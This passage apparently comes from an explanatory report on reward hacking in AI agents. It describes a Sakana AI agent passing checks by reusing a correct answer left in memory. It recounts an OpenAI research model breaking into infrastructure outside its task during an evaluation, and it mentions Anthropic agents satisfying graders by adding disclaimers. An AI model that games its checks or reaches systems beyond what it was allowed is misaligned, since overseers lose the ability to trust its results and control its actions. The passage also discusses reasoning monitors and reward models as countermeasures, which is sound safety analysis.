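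Developers can also miss cheating. In 2025, Sakana AI released an agent for speeding up programs that run on graphics chips. Some of the agent's programs passed their checks by reusing a correct answer that the reference program had left in memory. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* notes that Sakana had not detected this, and that independent researchers found it only after the release.

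After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI ran the closest thing to a controlled comparison, using a new evaluation that measures how often a model breaks into infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its commercial products. The July attack is therefore a poor guide to how often those products would do the same. But the model itself was the same, so the tendency may return in a different setting.

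By late August, OpenAI had shut down the research model, disabled ExploitGym and begun to cut off its agents' routes to the internet. It had also extended automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning to training and evaluation runs of its leading models, aiming to alert staff within 30 minutes. The company says this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents described their plans openly, but staff had also received the alert on 27 June and let the evaluation continue.

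OpenAI also plans to make wider use of reward models that penalise misaligned behaviour during training. This could stop training from reinforcing the tricks its agents learned. However, a reward model is also a grader, and agents might learn to satisfy it with new tricks, as Anthropic's agents satisfied theirs by adding disclaimers.
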